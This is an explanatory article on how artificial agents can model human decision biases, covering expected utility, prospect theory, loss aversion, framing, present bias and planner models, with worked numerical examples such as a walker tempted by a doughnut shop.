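# Modelling human biases and emotion in artificial agents

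## Rational choice and the systematic ways people depart from it

Modelling human biases and emotion in artificial agents is a field on the border of artificial intelligence, psychology and economics. Its researchers try to give machines a realistic account of how people decide. People misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and believe what suits them, and hunger or fear can make these tendencies worse. A program that recommends, assists or negotiates for people will misread them if it assumes that they always do what is best by their own standards. It should also not copy their errors in its own decisions. A bias here means a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational choice.

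### The standard

For choices under risk the usual rule is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. If a lottery L yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

and a rational person takes the option with the largest sum. The rule rests on a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out, anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences must rank every pair of options without going in circles, and no option may be infinitely better than another. They must also satisfy independence: if she prefers P to Q, she prefers a gamble that mixes P with some third option R to the same gamble with Q in P's place.

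For beliefs the rule is Bayesian updating. After an observation o, her belief in a state of the world s should be

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

that is, proportional to how likely s seemed before, times how likely s made the observation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began cataloguing departures from these rules in the 1970s, tested this one with a story about a taxi. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time identifies the cab in a night-time accident as Blue. Blue cabs correctly named make up 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 of cases, and Green cabs mistaken for Blue 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, so the chance that the cab was Blue is 12/29, about 0.41. The commonest answer among several hundred people was 0.8. They had taken over the witness's reliability and left out how rare Blue cabs are.

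A person whose preferences are consistent over time multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by γᵈ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay reduces the utility by the same proportion, so the passing of time alone never changes which of two dated outcomes she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the classic violation, in which someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If utility is proportional to money, the first choice requires a daily γ below about 0.91 and the second requires one above it. When day 30 arrives, this person will switch to the $100.

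### Choosing in sequence

Most behaviour is a sequence of choices in which each action affects the situation the person faces next, so a single lottery models it poorly. The standard mathematical model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r that assigns utility to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

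A policy specifies what a person does in each state, or the probability of each action. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The term is useful because it separates what someone wants from how she turns those wants into actions. The paper defines a rational planner as one that always returns a policy with the highest expected value, and an irrational planner as one that returns a worse policy for at least one reward function.

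The rational planner works by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth whatever its best action brings at once plus the discounted worth of the place that action leads to. V appears on both sides, so one starts from a guess and applies the equation again and again until the values settle. If the process has a definite end, one can simply work backwards from it.

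In a hypothetical example adapted from Evans et al., a woman looking for a meal walks down a street that passes a doughnut shop after three steps and reaches a café after five. She eats only once, and each meal has one utility on arrival and a second one step later. The doughnut brings pleasure followed by regret, while the café meal is modestly enjoyable at first and satisfying afterwards.

| | Steps from start | On arrival | One step later | Total |
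|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | 3 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Café | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

She sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop she goes in.

With no discounting (γ = 1), the backward calculation gives going in a value of 4 at the shop door and walking on a value of 9, so the rational policy is to walk on. With these utilities, discounting at a constant rate cannot explain why she would plan on the café and then go in for the doughnut. If γ = 0.9, the doughnut is worth 4.4 at the door and the café 6.8. From the starting point they are worth 3.2 and 5.0, both smaller by the same factor of 0.9³. The doughnut is worth more than the café only if γ is below about 0.79, and then it is worth more from the starting point too, so she would never have planned on the café.

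### Random error and bias

Perhaps she just slipped. The most popular way to allow for slips is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more probable but not certain:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here π is the policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing from there. The constant β sets how reliably the person chooses well. As β grows without limit, she approaches perfect choice, and at β = 0 she picks at random. In this model, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is sensible, and all error is random noise.

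The probability that the walker at the door goes in is 1/(1 + e^(5β)), since the café is worth 5 more than the doughnut. That comes to about 0.7 per cent at β = 1, 38 per cent at β = 0.1, and exactly half at β = 0. It never exceeds half, so if she goes in on three mornings out of four, no value of β fits. Someone who keeps the Boltzmann model has to change the utilities instead and conclude that she values the doughnut more than the café, by about 1.1/β. Observing more mornings only makes them more confident in this wrong estimate, because random slips tend to cancel out over many observations but a repeated temptation does not.

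Evans and colleagues make the same point with the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats her smoking as a noisy attempt to get what she wants may predict her next cigarette very well and still infer her values incorrectly. This is the practical reason to distinguish bias from random error, and it is why so much work in the field replaces the rational planner with a biased one.

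### Is the standard the right one?

All this takes for granted that the standard deserves its authority. Economists and philosophers have argued about that since 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem aimed at expected utility. In dollars, and with a draw from 100 numbered tickets, it runs like this:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
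| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. But A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, and on those tickets C is identical to A and D to B. Ignoring the tickets on which each pair pays the same, choosing A over B implies that 0.11u($1M) is greater than 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0), and choosing D over C implies the reverse. No utility function allows both, and the pair of choices violates independence.

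Over lunch at a conference in Paris, Allais tried the problem on Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms became the canonical statement of the theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. He later reconsidered the problem, reversed one of the two preferences, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though reversing the other would also have restored consistency. Allais saw no error in the original answers. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows from the record of the conference that Allais meant the problem as an argument about the "rational man", not as a finding about how real people behave. He thought a prudent person who understands probability perfectly well can have good reason to choose A and D.

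Mongin describes a 1974 test of this disagreement by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. Subjects first made their choices. Those who had followed expected utility then read an argument for Allais's side, those who had violated it read one for Savage's, and everyone chose again. At the end, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would. In a second experiment, 39 new subjects rated the two arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly followed expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no conclusion. The groups were small, but the results do not easily support the view that people who violate the axiom are merely confused and will follow it once someone explains it.

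The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that behaviour is irrational for a person if she wants to change it after seeing it analysed. By this criterion, choosing A and D was a mistake for Savage but is not a mistake for someone who still chooses them after hearing his argument. A designer who programs an agent to treat every Allais-type choice as a bias is therefore taking a position on a disputed question.

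Some philosophers have built theories on which the choices are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes one of these, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r(p) of the probability p of doing at least that well. Let r(p) = p², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then A scores 1 and B 0.9901, while D scores 0.02 and C 0.0121, which matches Allais's pattern. However, people who choose by such rules can turn down free information and make plans that they later abandon. Another approach keeps expected utility but redescribes the outcome, so that winning nothing in B becomes "nothing, and regret". Critics reply that if outcomes may be redescribed at will, any choice can be made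 to fit the theory.

### Limited minds and real environments

A separate criticism is that the standard ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Savage himself noted that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must, to comply fully with the theory, first compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Resource rationality takes such limits into account and holds that many biases result from the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe it as maximising expected utility subject to computational costs and cognitive limits. Computer science has a similar idea, bounded optimality, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, explain as deciding at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

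Deriving biases from costs appeals to people who model human behaviour because the approach generalises. Expected utility applies to any situation but often predicts wrongly. The long list of biases that followed Kahneman and Tversky describes particular situations better, but Ho and Griffiths point out that it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. If a bias follows from a cost, a modeller can work out what happens when the cost changes. However, a modeller who can choose the costs freely after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour come out optimal, so the choice of costs needs independent evidence.

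Defenders of ecological rationality, of whom the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best known, reject more of the standard. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues argue that whether a mental shortcut is rational depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. The best evidence comes from comparing how well shortcuts and statistical methods predict. One shortcut, tallying, counts the cues for and against an option and ignores their weights. Another, take-the-best, uses only the most valid cue that distinguishes the options. On many data sets, both have predicted new cases better than linear regression, particularly when there were few cases to learn from. In these cases, ignoring information improves accuracy as well as saving effort, so there is no trade-off between the two.

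The same critics also scrutinize the experiments. The "correct" answer of 12/29 in the taxi problem depends on assumptions about how witnesses testify that the question doesn't state. People who think a coin is more likely to give heads-heads-heads-tails, in that order, than four heads in a row are wrong about exactly four tosses, since each sequence has a 1 in 16 chance. But in five tosses, four of the 32 possible sequences contain heads-heads-heads-tails and only three contain four heads in a row, so someone whose experience consists of longer series of tosses has learned something true. Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer that the dispute was largely about words. That seems right in some cases but not others, since whether a shortcut is an error affects whether an assistant should try to correct it.

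Expected utility can still serve as a standard, but showing that someone departs from it is not enough to show that she is making a mistake. That claim needs separate support. In the walker's case, the support is that the example stipulates her utilities. Limited computation hardly excuses her either, since she only has to compare 4 with 9.

### What the agent has to do

An artificial agent that assists this walker may have to predict what she will do, learn what she wants, and act for her. Each task uses a different part of the model.

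To predict whether a person will go to a doughnut shop or a café each morning, an agent needs her policy. It might learn that policy from a record of past mornings, as long as nothing changes. If the doughnut shop moves or the café closes, the agent needs her reward function and her planner, including the effect of temptation, to work out the new policy. Ho and Griffiths call any model that goes from beliefs and desires to behaviour a forward model. Learning what she wants requires an inverse model, which goes from behaviour back to desires. When the agent sees her go into the doughnut shop, it has to assume something about her planner to infer her utilities. If it assumes a Boltzmann planner, which leaves out temptation, it ranks those utilities in the wrong order.

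An agent acting for her needs to know her reward function but not her planner, at least where her own later choices do not affect the result. If she has asked it to bring lunch to her desk, she passes no shop, so it should bring the café meal. If it proposes to meet her at the café, it has to consider how the shop on the way might affect her choice.

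## Choosing which biases to model

An agent that has to predict the walker needs a planner with the same bias as the walker, but psychologists have described far more biases than any model can include. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of catalogued cognitive biases at about 200. It selects 20 for designers of AI systems, four for each of five stages of a decision: the presentation of information, its interpretation, the value people attach to things, recall, and the decision itself. It sorts the biases by stage because there is no widely accepted theory of what causes them.

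These 20 entries are more useful as a reading list than as components for a model. They include take-the-best, although that single-cue shortcut often predicts better than linear regression. Framing and risk aversion are listed separately, although one model produces both. Loss aversion and overconfidence are missing. Each entry has only a one-line description, with nothing a modeller could implement.

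It helps modellers to ask whether a bias alters the calculation's utilities, its probabilities or its discounting of the future. The probabilities come from information, and the utilities come partly from memories of earlier experience. People depart from the standard in all of these.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory alters both the utilities and the probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) started from pairs of choices that expected utility cannot jointly explain. Most subjects preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four. Economists call this reversal the common-ratio effect.

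Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the model its present form and the numbers that most people still plug into it. An outcome x counts as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what the person has now. Its value is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes the second hundred dollars matter less than the first, in either direction. The factor 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, usually written λ, and it makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Probabilities go through a weighting function,

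w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses. It raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. If a prospect has only one gain and one loss, its value is the weighted sum of the two. With several gains, the weight on each is w(chance of doing at least that well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better), and losses work the same way starting from the worst. Buchak's theory of rational choice uses the same device, but Tversky and Kahneman meant only to describe what people do.

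Take a 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. Its expected value is +$5. Under prospect theory the gain has a value of 62.6 and a weight of 0.421, and the loss has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454:

V = 0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −32.5

Refusing the bet has a value of 0, so the model predicts a refusal.

For prospects with a single gain or loss, the formula yields what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. For each prospect, the table shows the sure amount that has the same value under the formula and the median amount their subjects gave.

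| Prospect | Expected value | Formula | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

People overpay for long shots and insurance. They settle for too little when they will probably win, and gamble when they will probably lose. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed all four tendencies.

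Those 25 were graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and each of the famous numbers is a median across them. Together, the medians don't describe a typical student. With all of them in place, the formula requires a possible gain of $274 to balance an even chance of losing $100, but the same students' median answer was $202. The numbers also work badly outside the range of stakes they were fitted to. At Allais's stakes, the formula ranks B above A, against the majority's choice. The weighting function does reproduce the asymmetry that Allais exploited, since moving from a 99 per cent chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight of a gain, while moving from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.009. But the exponent of 0.88, fitted to sums of up to $400, makes $5 million worth about four times as much as $1 million, and that outweighs the extra weight given to certainty.

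The qualitative patterns have held up well. In 2020 a team gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. In the pooled answers, 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems replicated, though 77 per cent of the effects in individual countries were smaller than the original ones. The reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses, held up least well. One pair of problems that tests it replicated in only 16 per cent of the countries.

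Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices in that study. This figure overstates the support for the theory, because any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The 47 per cent that only prospect theory could explain is more informative. The 1979 problems also do not measure λ, so replicating them does not settle the argument about loss aversion.

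### How large is loss aversion?

In the best-known demonstration, in 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some of their subjects and asked what they would sell them for. The median price was $7.12, while people without a mug would pay $2.87 for one. A third group could choose between a mug and a sum of money, the same choice the sellers had, but did not yet own a mug. They valued it at $3.12, so most of the gap seems to come from giving something up.

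The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that this and much of the other evidence does not show that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. People may keep the mug because they have no strong reason to do anything else. Gal had found that people asked to swap a coin for an equivalent coin mostly keep the one they have, though they would lose nothing by swapping. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the mugs and about people's preference for the status quo. He finds risky bets to be better evidence, but concludes that loss aversion there depends on the size of the stakes and on whether refusing the bet counts as the status quo.

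Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with five samples totalling 17,720 people. They found loss aversion in all five, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the domain. The result partly supports both sides. On average, people did weigh losses more heavily than gains, but using a single λ for all people and all choices would be wrong.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Earlier pooled figures were lower. *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) reports two of them: 1.31, from 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses, and 1.49 to 1.73, from 33 studies of how shoppers choose brands.

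Whether the difference matters depends on the bet. Using the 1992 curvature and weights, one can calculate how large λ must be before the model predicts that someone will refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100.

| Possible gain | Model refuses if λ is above |
|---|---|
| $110 | 1.01 |
| $150 | 1.32 |
| $200 | 1.71 |
| $250 | 2.08 |

Every published average of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, predicts that people will refuse to risk $100 to win $110. When the possible win is $200, some averages predict that people will accept and others that they will refuse, so an agent advising on such bets would have to estimate each person's λ.

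### Framing and the movable reference point

If people judge outcomes as gains or losses, describing the same outcome differently can change their choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, participants chose how to respond to a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, 22 per cent chose the certain option.

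Many Labs, a project that reran classic experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, found this effect again in 2014 at about half its original size. Critics also objected that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so readers might take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a replication in which the effect remained when the descriptions left nothing out.

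Prospect theory does not predict where the reference point will be, and Tversky and Kahneman say that they have no formal theory of framing. Suppose the person offered the $110/$100 bet already thinks of the $110 as hers. Refusing now counts as a certain loss of $110, with a value of −140.8, and the bet becomes an even chance of losing $210 or nothing, with a value of −112.9. With the same 1992 parameters, the model now predicts that she will accept. Modellers could explain either answer if they picked the reference point after seeing the choice, so they need to fix it in advance, for instance at the person's current holdings or at what she had good reason to expect.

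### Is it risk, or is it complexity?

Researchers have recently disagreed about what these patterns are. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 holding $25 and 10 holding nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays its contents. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it opens every box, adds up the money and divides by 100, so this set always pays $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is an error.

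People made the same errors in mirrors as in lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors, and loss aversion about 80 per cent as strong, even though nobody could lose money at the relevant margins. Those who departed furthest from expected value in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent of the subjects showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists have read as attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when a value takes a lot of effort to work out.

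Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu think the subjects were confused, and Simonsohn explains why on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. About 21 per cent of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments.

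Confused or careless answers can even look like the distorted probability weighting that prospect theory describes. Someone who ticks answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will average around $12.50, which is far too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far too little for a 90 per cent chance.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free subjects, mean valuations of mirrors still differ from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated. Both accounts are right, because many of the people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, and those who got them wrong mostly erred in the same direction.

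In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) report several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied the common-ratio effect and the avoidance of small risks, and checked which participants understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Among those who understood, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but shrank sharply in the riskless ones. This is good evidence that confusion produced much of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices in these experiments, though the researchers did not test loss aversion or the full fourfold pattern in this way.

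Complexity should still have some role in the model. Across a million choices in 11,000 problems, people chose more erratically when lotteries were harder to compare, and this extra noise could look like risk aversion. To predict choices, modellers should probably let noise increase with the difficulty of the problem, then check how much probability weighting the model still needs. They can also test whether a client dislikes a bet because the arithmetic is hard or because of her preferences by showing her the expected value, which should reduce her dislike only if the arithmetic caused it.

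### Judging how likely something is

So far the probabilities have been given in the problem. Usually people have to estimate them, and their estimates contain characteristic errors before any weighting function applies.

Leaving out the rarity of Blue cabs in the taxi problem is an example of base-rate neglect, which a modeller can represent by adding an exponent α to Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s)^α × p(o | s)

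With α = 1 the chance that the cab was Blue is 0.41, with α = 0.5 it is 0.63, and with α = 0 it is 0.80, which is the answer people most often give. A 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky gives an idea of the usual size of α. Participants read personality sketches from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that the pool had 70 engineers, and the other that it had 30. If the second group judges a sketch 50 per cent likely to describe an engineer, the first group should judge it about 84 per cent likely. The average answers were 50 per cent in the second group and 55 per cent in the first, which corresponds to an α of about 0.12.

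It would be a mistake to build that value of α into an agent as a fact about people, because it depends at least as much on how the problem is presented as on the person. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the experiments in 2017 and found that when problems stated frequencies ("15 of every 100 cabs") instead of percentages, correct answers rose from about 4 per cent to about 24 per cent, so most people still fail with frequencies.

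Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists in which one sex had the famous names and the other had slightly more names. Of the 99 people who then compared the numbers, 80 thought the sex with the famous names was more frequent. This finding has held up better than their other well-known demonstration, in which people judged that letters such as K occur more often at the start of a word than in third place. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates did not follow availability. Even where the effect is real, modelling it requires knowing what comes easily to a particular person's mind, and an agent seldom has that information. It may have a proxy, such as what she has recently read or what happened to her last week.

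Overconfidence covers several different things, including excessive precision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true answer, 426 of 1,000 ranges missed it, when about 20 should have. Finance executives do no better on their own subject. In data collected by Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues, their 80 per cent ranges for stock-market returns contained the actual return 36 per cent of the time. Excessive precision is one of the more dependable findings in the field, and one can model it by narrowing the person's probability distribution.

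Overrating one's own performance is a much less consistent bias. Don Moore and Paul Healy showed in 2008 that on hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. A single "overconfidence" parameter would therefore have the wrong sign in about half the situations where a modeller might use it.

A related error is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The forecasts averaged 33.9 days, and the actual times averaged 55.5. Even the students' worst-case forecasts averaged only 48.6 days. Multiplying each forecast by about 1.6 would have corrected the average, but the same factor would not work for short tasks, whose duration people often overestimate. Part of the error may also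 come from hoping to finish soon. A fixed multiplier does not represent motives, which are needed to model wishful thinking and confirmation bias.

### Time

Present bias is an extra preference for whatever is available right now. Economists usually measure it with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Everything that is not immediate is multiplied by a constant β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting at a constant rate. With β = 1 there is no bias. (This β has nothing to do with the β of Boltzmann rationality; the two literatures happen to have picked the same letter.)

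Richard Thaler's 1981 survey is the classic source on how people discount delayed rewards. He asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. People seemed to discount the early part of a delay much more steeply than the rest.

Later estimates of the effect for money are smaller. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025) draws on 86 studies and corrects for selective reporting, the tendency to publish striking results. It puts β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857), and found no sign of selective reporting for the latter. An earlier compilation of 62 papers gave 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using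 Convex Time Budgets* (2021) covers only experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. Its 220 estimates vary widely between studies, mainly because of the type of reward, though that explanation is less clear after correcting for selective reporting.

The gap between money and other rewards makes sense, because a person who gets $100 today rather than next week need not spend it any sooner. The gap also changes what a model should predict. Someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, with no other discounting, takes the $100 only if β is below 0.91. At the average β for money, she waits. If she is choosing between a serving of something now and a 10 per cent better serving tomorrow, she takes the one now at the average β of 0.75. The β for effort falls between the two, so people put off unpleasant work more readily than the money figure implies,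 but less readily than the figure for things they consume implies.

### Anchors and memories

Anchoring occurs when information that should not matter influences people's estimates. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. A 55-point difference in the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference in the estimates, as if people had taken a weighted average of the wheel's number, with a weight of 0.36, and their own guess of about 34 per cent, with a weight of 0.64.

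Anchoring is one of the most robust effects in psychology when people estimate unfamiliar quantities. Many Labs tested four such questions and found larger effects than in the original study. The evidence for prices is mixed. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that people would bid far more for wine and chocolates after writing down a high number from their social security card. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried similar experiments in 2012, they found very weak effects. An agent should therefore expect anchoring when it helps people estimate quantities, but it has less reason to when it predicts what they will pay.

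Memory can distort what people think they want. In 1993 Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and more, but ended less painfully.

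Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule. People remember an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it went on, which he called duration neglect. If the cold water rates 8 for pain throughout and the warmer water 6 at the end, people will remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 7. Similarly, colonoscopy patients had procedures lasting between 4 and 69 minutes, and the length had almost no bearing on how bad they said it had been.

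A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues confirmed both findings, but it also found that the plain average of all the moments predicted people's memories about as well as the peak and the end did. For most experiences the two measures give similar values, so the simpler average is enough. The peak-end rule is worth adding where an experience changes sharply at the end.

### Which biases earn a place

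Including every bias that has some evidence behind it makes it hard to identify the right model of a person. Twenty biases that are each either present or absent allow more than a million models, not counting differences in parameter values, and many of them will fit the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent with such a list sees the walker go into the doughnut shop. Present bias can explain her choice, but so can availability (she can smell the doughnuts), anchoring on the first menu she sees, or a reference point that has shifted so that walking past feels like a loss. If she walks on, the agent can cite status quo bias, since she had planned to go to the café. Because some bias can explain whatever she does, the agent learns nothing from her choice about whether she prefers doughnuts or the café. It would have done better to record her behaviour without inferring her motives.

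Overlap between biases causes problems even inside a single well-tested model. Someone who is just indifferent to an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 has a loss aversion λ of 2 if value is proportional to money and she weighs both chances equally. With the 1992 curvature and weights, the same indifference gives λ = 1.71. Her answer to this one bet fits both descriptions equally well. Estimating the curvature and the weights separately requires other bets, such as ones with only gains, so each added bias increases the data needed.

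A reasonable rule is to include a bias if it replicates, is large in the domain being modelled, has a parameter that is stable within a person, and changes the prediction. Its size must be measured in that domain because it can vary between domains, as the two values of β for present bias show. For example, an effect measured on students' guesses about Africa is a poor guide to how much they will pay for wine.

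Stability within a person is the hardest condition to meet. When Tversky and Kahneman put the same gambles to the same people in separate sessions, the answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. They advise combining many problems before comparing individuals. In the 19-country study, a person's choices most commonly fitted prospect theory alone on five of 13 contrasts, so a pattern found in the group is often absent in an individual. A commentary on Springer Nature Communities calls prospect theory's failure to account for individual differences a central weakness. Renato Frey and colleagues, who gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking, reported in 2017 that answers to questionnaires were far more stable over six months than choices between gambles.

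Present bias is somewhat more stable. Cheung, Tymula and Wang measured it in 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, for money and for healthy and unhealthy foods. A student's bias for one kind of reward was moderately correlated with her bias for another, and the measures predicted drinking and school performance. An agent can therefore use someone's spending to make a first guess about her eating, but should revise the guess once it sees what she eats. If a parameter is not stable at all, the agent may still use the population average to predict how a group will behave, but it should not treat that average as a trait of the person it is serving.

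Applying the rule to the walker removes most of the biases on the list. She faces no gamble and no unknown quantity, so loss aversion, probability weighting and anchoring don't apply, at least while the reference point stays where it is. The peak-end rule does apply, because she has eaten both meals before. The doughnut's moments are 8 and then −4, so its peak and end average 2. The café's are 3 and then 6, so its peak is also its end and it scores 6. She would remember the café as better, but it already has the higher utility, so the model can leave out the peak-end rule.

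That leaves present bias. At the shop door, the pleasure of the doughnut is immediate and everything else is in the future, so with no other discounting the doughnut is worth 8 − 4β and the café 9β. She goes in if β is below 8/13, or about 0.62. The average β for non-monetary rewards, 0.75, is too high. It makes the doughnut worth 5 and the café 6.75, so an agent that relied on it would expect her to walk on. If her own β is 0.5, the doughnut is worth 2 and the café 4.5 at the start of the street, so she sets out for the café. At the door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café still 4.5, so she goes in for the doughnut.

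## Writing a bias into a model of how someone plans

To predict the walker on other streets, an agent needs present bias inside the equation she plans with. Chan and colleagues have a general method for this. They start from the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

and change one part of it at a time. Each change has a parameter that sets the strength of the bias.

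| Part changed | What replaces it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Σ xᵢe^(βxᵢ) / Σ e^(βxᵢ), where xᵢ is the value of action i | β: rational as it grows, random at 0 |
| Transition probabilities (illusion of control) | P(s′)ⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | n: accurate at 1, certain of the likeliest outcome as it grows |
| Reward (loss aversion) | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 − r) for losses | c: the weight on losses |
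| Sum of present and future (caring only for the peak) | the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | α: only the best moment counts at 1, only the present at 0 |
| Discount factor | a smaller γ | γ: only the present counts at 0 |
| Horizon | only h rounds of updating | h: only the present counts at 1 |

These changes were chosen to cover the whole equation, so the formulas are simple stand-ins, not the best fits to human data. The walker's change of mind at the door is a hard test for these formulas.

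### One part at a time

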